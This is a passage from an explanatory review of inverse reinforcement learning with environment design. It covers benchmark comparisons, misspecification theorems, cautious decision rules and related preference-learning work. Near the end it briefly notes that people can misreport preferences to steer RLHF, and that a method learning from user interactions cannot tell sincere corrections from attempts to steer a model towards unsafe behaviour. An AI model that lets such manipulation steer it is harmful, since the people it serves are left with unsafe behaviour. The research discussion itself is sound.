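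In the maze task, adding trajectories from a single maze hardly improved AIRL's score in the demo environments. ED-AIRL's score rose steadily as it received trajectories from new mazes, and levelled off at about 65 after 25 trajectories from five mazes.

AIRL went wrong by learning a reward that depends on the order in which the agent collects the maze's several targets. The agent actually earns a point for each target, in any order, minus a small penalty for moving. Even a state-only reward can depend on the order, because the state records which targets the agent already has. In the base maze, the expert collects the target on the right first, then the middle one, then the one on the left. AIRL's reward favoured this sequence, and if a wall blocked the target on the right, it penalized the agent for collecting the others. The reward from ED-AIRL favoured no particular order and still encouraged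 the agent to collect the remaining targets when some were out of reach.

### Where imitation does better

Some methods copy the expert's behaviour directly instead of learning a reward. *Behavioural cloning* treats this as ordinary prediction of the expert's action in a given state. GAIL copies the expert by training a policy against a classifier. Both learned only from the base environment. A third method, RIME, from *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022), trains a single policy to imitate several experts, each from a different environment. Like DR-AIRL, it was given randomly chosen environments. The table adds a fifth task, the Ant robot, which appears only in the appendix of the 2024 paper.

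| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 | −45 |

The Hopper scores for behavioural cloning are uncertain. The appendix gives 32 in the demo environments and 27 in the test environments, but the main results table and the slides for the ICML talk give −12 and −6. The second pair is the same as GAIL's scores on HalfCheetah, so it is probably a copying error.

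On Swimmer, copying the base expert worked better than any learned reward. It scored above 100, so either the altered environments made high scores easier or the experts trained there were not very good. Because a policy that ignores the changes does well, Swimmer is a poor test of whether a reward transfers. It is also one of only two tasks in the main results table where environment design beat random choice.

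On Ant, all three IRL methods did much worse than a random policy, with DR-AIRL scoring −95 and AIRL −97. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis knew that AIRL fails on the standard version of this robot and that earlier successes had used modified versions. They kept the default settings to test whether using several environments would help, but it did not.

Chae and colleagues had reported good results for RIME when gravity or mass changed. The 2024 paper suggests that RIME did poorly here because these environments differed from one another much more. A simpler explanation for the maze is that the agent observes its position and which targets it has collected, but not the walls. A single policy therefore cannot adapt to each maze's walls, while the IRL methods train a new policy for each maze. In the small random environments of Villin and colleagues, RIME came closer to the regret rule.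 Its worst loss, multiplied by 100, was 4.9 against the rule's 3.3 in the even set, and 24.5 against 16.5 in the uneven one.

For the IRL methods, the researchers train a policy on the learned reward in each test environment before scoring it, whereas they score the imitation learning methods without further training. Being able to retrain is the main reason to learn a reward, but it requires a simulator of the new conditions or a safe way to train in them.

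### Unstable training

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis found AIRL and related methods unstable, so they averaged the reward estimates from the last ten turns of each contest and collected several demonstrations per environment.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) identified a problem that directly affects the tests above. They trained new policies from scratch on rewards learned by a GAIL-style method. These policies often did far worse than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from, and on Ant they earned a negative score. In modern adversarial methods, the policy and the reward change together in small steps, so the classifier can become specialized in the current policy's behaviour and no longer guide an untrained policy. Sapora and colleagues reduced the problem considerably by keeping the runs of all past policies, averaging several classifiers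 and occasionally restarting the policy.

ED-AIRL relies on training policies from scratch, both to choose environments and to evaluate the learned reward. A low score may therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that a new policy could not learn from it. This may also explain part of the difference between GAIL and AIRL on Ant, since GAIL's score comes from the policy trained against the discriminator, while AIRL's comes from a new policy trained on the learned reward.

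Newer methods avoid adversarial training. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the reward can change in each update, so that the expert's behaviour never becomes less likely under the learned reward. This guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact optimal policy every time. The practical version, PIRO, instead trains the policy for a few rounds and applies an adjustable penalty to large reward changes. With a single expert trajectory per task, PIRO scored 5,967 on Ant, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 991 for AIRL. It scored 12,587 on HalfCheetah, against AIRL's 2,251, and 3,362 on Hopper, against AIRL's 13.5, although GAIL did slightly better on Hopper with 3,536. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL, so using PIRO for environment design would further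 slow a method that already fits two new rewards per round.

Those scores come from the environments in which the expert acted. Chen and colleagues tested transfer only on a simulated lunar lander with added wind, where the retrained policy landed in most of the runs they show. They did not combine demonstrations from several environments. Villin and colleagues combine them without a classifier by solving for the optimal policies at every reward update, but so far only in small problems. To scale up, they propose learning features with a neural network and applying their selection rule to its last layer.

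## What the method assumes about people, and its bearing on AI alignment

The ICML slides by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis list "Ensures AI alignment" among the merits of inverse reinforcement learning. Alignment here means that an AI system pursues what people actually want. The paper makes a more practical case, that human demonstrations are expensive and that a learned reward should still work when conditions change.

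The second point does bear on alignment, because a system that has learned the wrong reward can behave perfectly as long as its surroundings stay the same. The agent that values only the nearest goal does so in the first maze, and no amount of testing there would expose the error. Environment design looks for conditions that would expose it before anyone relies on the system.

"Ensures" is still too strong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a skill needs a reward that produces good behaviour, whether or not it matches what the demonstrator wanted. Someone who wants to learn a person's preferences needs the reward itself to be correct. Alignment requires a correct reward wherever a system will face situations that nobody has demonstrated, and the learner can recover one only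 if its assumptions about the person hold.

### The same reward everywhere

Pooling demonstrations from several environments makes sense only if the person wants the same things in all of them. This is plausible when the environments differ only by a few obstacles. But Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis also count a different car, location or time of day as a new environment for a driving task, and a driver may care more about speed in the morning and more about quiet at night. Unless the state records the hour, the learner has to fit the same reward to morning and night driving, and that reward may describe neither well. Recording the hour solves the problem, but someone has to know beforehand that it matters.

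The learned reward also depends only on the state, whereas people often care about how they do something as well as where they end up. The continuous maze in the 2024 paper breaks this assumption, because its true reward includes a small penalty for moving, which a state-only reward cannot express. This probably did little harm. For a robot that helps a patient out of bed, how it acts is most of what matters, and the designer would have to include this in the state, for instance as pressure on the patient's skin.

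### An expert in unfamiliar surroundings

The Boltzmann model allows for slips, but it assumes that the person knows the whole layout and can work out the value of every route. Someone who has just entered a new maze may overlook a gap in a wall and take the long way round. The learner will then assign a higher probability to something unpleasant being near the gap. Environment design makes such errors more likely than ordinary IRL does, because it keeps changing the environment in which the person is supposed to be an expert.

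The experiments avoided this difficulty because they had no human participants. In the grid mazes, the experts were programs that followed the Boltzmann model, so the learner's assumption about them was exactly right. In the continuous maze and the robot tasks, each environment had its own expert, which had trained with the new walls or altered gravity before demonstrating anything. A person could practise too, but this would add to the human effort the method is meant to save.

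The designer must be able to build or simulate conditions like those the system will later face. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that moving objects or adding obstacles takes little effort, and that users can build a few new candidates each round instead of preparing the full set at the start. Building such conditions is realistic for a warehouse robot, but much less so for an AI system whose most dangerous mistakes would occur in an emergency or in a situation nobody has thought of, which Lemma 4.1 therefore does not cover.

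### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper examines how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the learner draws false conclusions. It first counts a learned reward as correct if it leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward in the environment of the demonstrations. By this standard, a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is only guaranteed to succeed if that assumption is exactly right. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model only needs the person to take every action occasionally and the best ones most often, in whatever proportions. If the learned reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model can contain is a wrong value for the person's reliability.

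*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports more pessimistic results. It measures error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as in the Boltzmann model, even a tiny departure from the model can produce an error close to 1. For example, a person who very slightly prefers the left goal acts almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers the right goal, so a small deviation can reverse the inferred preference. The scale ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this case as a complete failure even though the mistake matters little to the person.

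A slightly wrong discount factor can cause larger errors. Suppose the learner assumes 0.91 and the person's true factor is 0.90. The learner can add 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, for any function Φ on the states, without changing the behaviour it predicts. As with the shaping term in AIRL, these additions cancel along a run. Under the person's factor of 0.90, they don't fully cancel, and a bonus of 0.01Φ(s′) remains for each step into s′. If Φ is 1,000 for some square, the learner may infer that the person gets a reward of 10 for entering it, ten times the reward for a goal. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can shift the result by about half the scale. The same is true of an error in the transition function, which matters for a method that relies on simulators.

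These theorems describe the worst case. A prior that keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 would rule out the example above, and so would a state-only reward, which cannot include a term that depends on both the old and the new square. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may soften their results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Demonstrations in more environments can correct some of these errors, but not all. The theorems cover behaviour in a single environment, and the 2024 paper on environment design did not test this, so the conclusion rests on how the methods work. Extra mazes can correct a mistake peculiar to one maze, such as the overlooked gap, because the person's behaviour in other mazes will contradict it. They cannot expose the false bonus in the discount example, because the shaping terms cancel in every layout.

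Biases that people carry from maze to maze can mislead the learner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large psychological literature showing that people discount the future unevenly and are often averse to risk, while most IRL methods assume neither. Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations, so a repeated bias makes it increasingly confident in a wrong reward. If each demonstration is twice as probable under some wrong reward as under the true one, ten demonstrations multiply the odds of the wrong reward over the true one by about a thousand. The calculated regret then falls to nearly zero in every maze, and the learner appears to have finished. The regret rule might make the problem worse by favouring mazes with long detours or risky shortcuts, where such biases show most.

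Observing a person in several environments at least makes it possible to notice a bad model of them. In a single environment, almost any behaviour will fit some reward. If no single reward fits the person's behaviour across five environments reasonably well, the assumptions about the person are probably wrong. ED-BIRL does not include this check, but it would be easy to add. Correcting the model is harder. Skalse and Abate recount a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's reward and their irrationality from the same data.

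### Acting cautiously on what remains unknown

Environment design tries to remove ambiguity about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what to do with the ambiguity that is left. Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit the data, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli keep the whole set F of rewards consistent with the feedback. For an agent that has to act in environment T, they choose the policy that attains

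min_π max_{R in F} [V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)].

The loss in brackets is the same as in the regret rule, but Lazzati and Metelli's rule uses the worst case over rewards instead of the average. In the earlier example, a learner that minimizes Bayesian regret crosses the square that has a 1% probability of being deadly. If the two routes are the only options, a learner that follows Lazzati and Metelli's rule takes the detour, because the detour loses at most 2 and crossing could lose 100.

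The value of the minimum measures how badly things could still go. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, one has to gather more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. An environment designer could also use it to decide whether another demonstration is worth the person's time.

The guarantee fails if a wrong model of the person excludes the true reward from F. But the framework can use looser models, such as one that keeps every reward under which the demonstrator lost at most t. A larger t covers more kinds of human error but makes the agent act more cautiously. So far, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

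### Showing people the machine's mistakes

In environment design, the person never sees what the learner has inferred. *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, by He and Dragan, provides this feedback to help an engineer write a reward function by hand. Before each revision, the system proposes a new environment, and the engineer sees how the robot would behave there under the current draft.

He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution took part, and each design process ran for four rounds. Rewards designed with the system's proposals led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than rewards designed on random scenes or on the most crowded ones. Some of the scenes that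 exposed flaws in the draft reward looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. In other scenes the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules used to count violations.

Unlike the 2024 paper, this study involved real people, who only had to recognize bad behaviour and fix the reward, not perform well in strange conditions themselves. But few people outside robotics can express their wishes as numerical weights. The system also models the engineer, assuming the draft reward is nearly optimal for the scenes considered. He and Dragan warn that unforeseen failures remain possible if the scenes available during development do not cover what the robot will meet later.

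### People who know that a machine is learning from them

A person who knows that a machine is watching may act differently in order to teach it. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes this as a game in which a human and a robot share the goal of maximizing the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The human's best action can then be one that would be wasteful if nobody were watching, because it gives the robot more information about the reward.

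A learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour will misjudge what the person values. Suppose two goals of equal value are 4 and 8 steps away, and the person walks to the farther one to point it out. With a discount factor of 0.9, an IRL algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour infers that this goal is worth at least 1.5 times as much as the other. Environment design makes teaching less necessary, since a wall in front of the nearer goal gives the person an ordinary reason to visit the farther one. But this works only if the person acts normally in the new environment instead of still trying to teach.

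*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2022), by Kleine Buening, Anne-Marie George and Dimitrakakis, studies a setting in which the learner commits to a policy without knowing the reward it shares with the human, and the human then responds. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the similarity to environment design. The learner's policy helps determine what the human's actions lead to, so committing to a policy is a way of designing an environment.

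People may also mislead the learner on purpose, especially when several of them influence one system. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for methods that learn from people's comparisons of outputs. They show that a single person who misreports their preferences can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But any method that gives nobody a reason to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k people. Under further assumptions, choosing a policy using a cautious median of everyone's estimated preferences nearly removes the incentive to lie, and the policy approaches the best one as people and data increase.

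The results do not cover demonstrations, but people who give demonstrations can have the same motive. Warehouse workers who know that their demonstrations will set the pace for everyone have a reason to work slowly, and a learner would mistake their slowness for a preference.

### Other kinds of feedback

Kleine Buening has since co-written two papers on learning from other sources, and neither uses designed environments. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations with comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. They use a separate model of how people produce each type of feedback, and all four types inform a single estimate of the reward. They changed the environments only after learning, to test the result. In grid worlds with more random movement, rewards learned from all four types held up better than those learned from one.

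All the feedback was synthetic, and some of it was designed to violate the learner's assumptions. The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops violated them, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were noisier than the learner assumed. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong value for the person's reliability is harmless, but their theorem assumes that the learner sees the whole policy, and here it saw only one recorded run. A noisier run is also less informative, so the wrong assumption may account for only part of the drop in performance.

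MAVRL could be useful for environment design because it estimates how uncertain each reward is without repeatedly solving for optimal policies. On the grids it took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a sampling method of the kind ED-BIRL uses. But it represents the uncertainty separately for each state and action, so it cannot represent a belief such as "one of these two squares is a goal, but not both". This is often the kind of uncertainty a new maze should resolve. Baur and colleagues leave the active choice of feedback to future work.

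*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train language models without an explicit reward function. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence and the user complains, the method recalculates how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had seen the complaint first. Training then makes each word less likely in future if its probability fell, and more likely if it rose. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the language model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which measures how well it follows instructions.

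The method also works when a person's preferences change, a possibility that the 2024 paper rules out. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour as well. They acknowledge that this flexibility carries a risk, because the method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.
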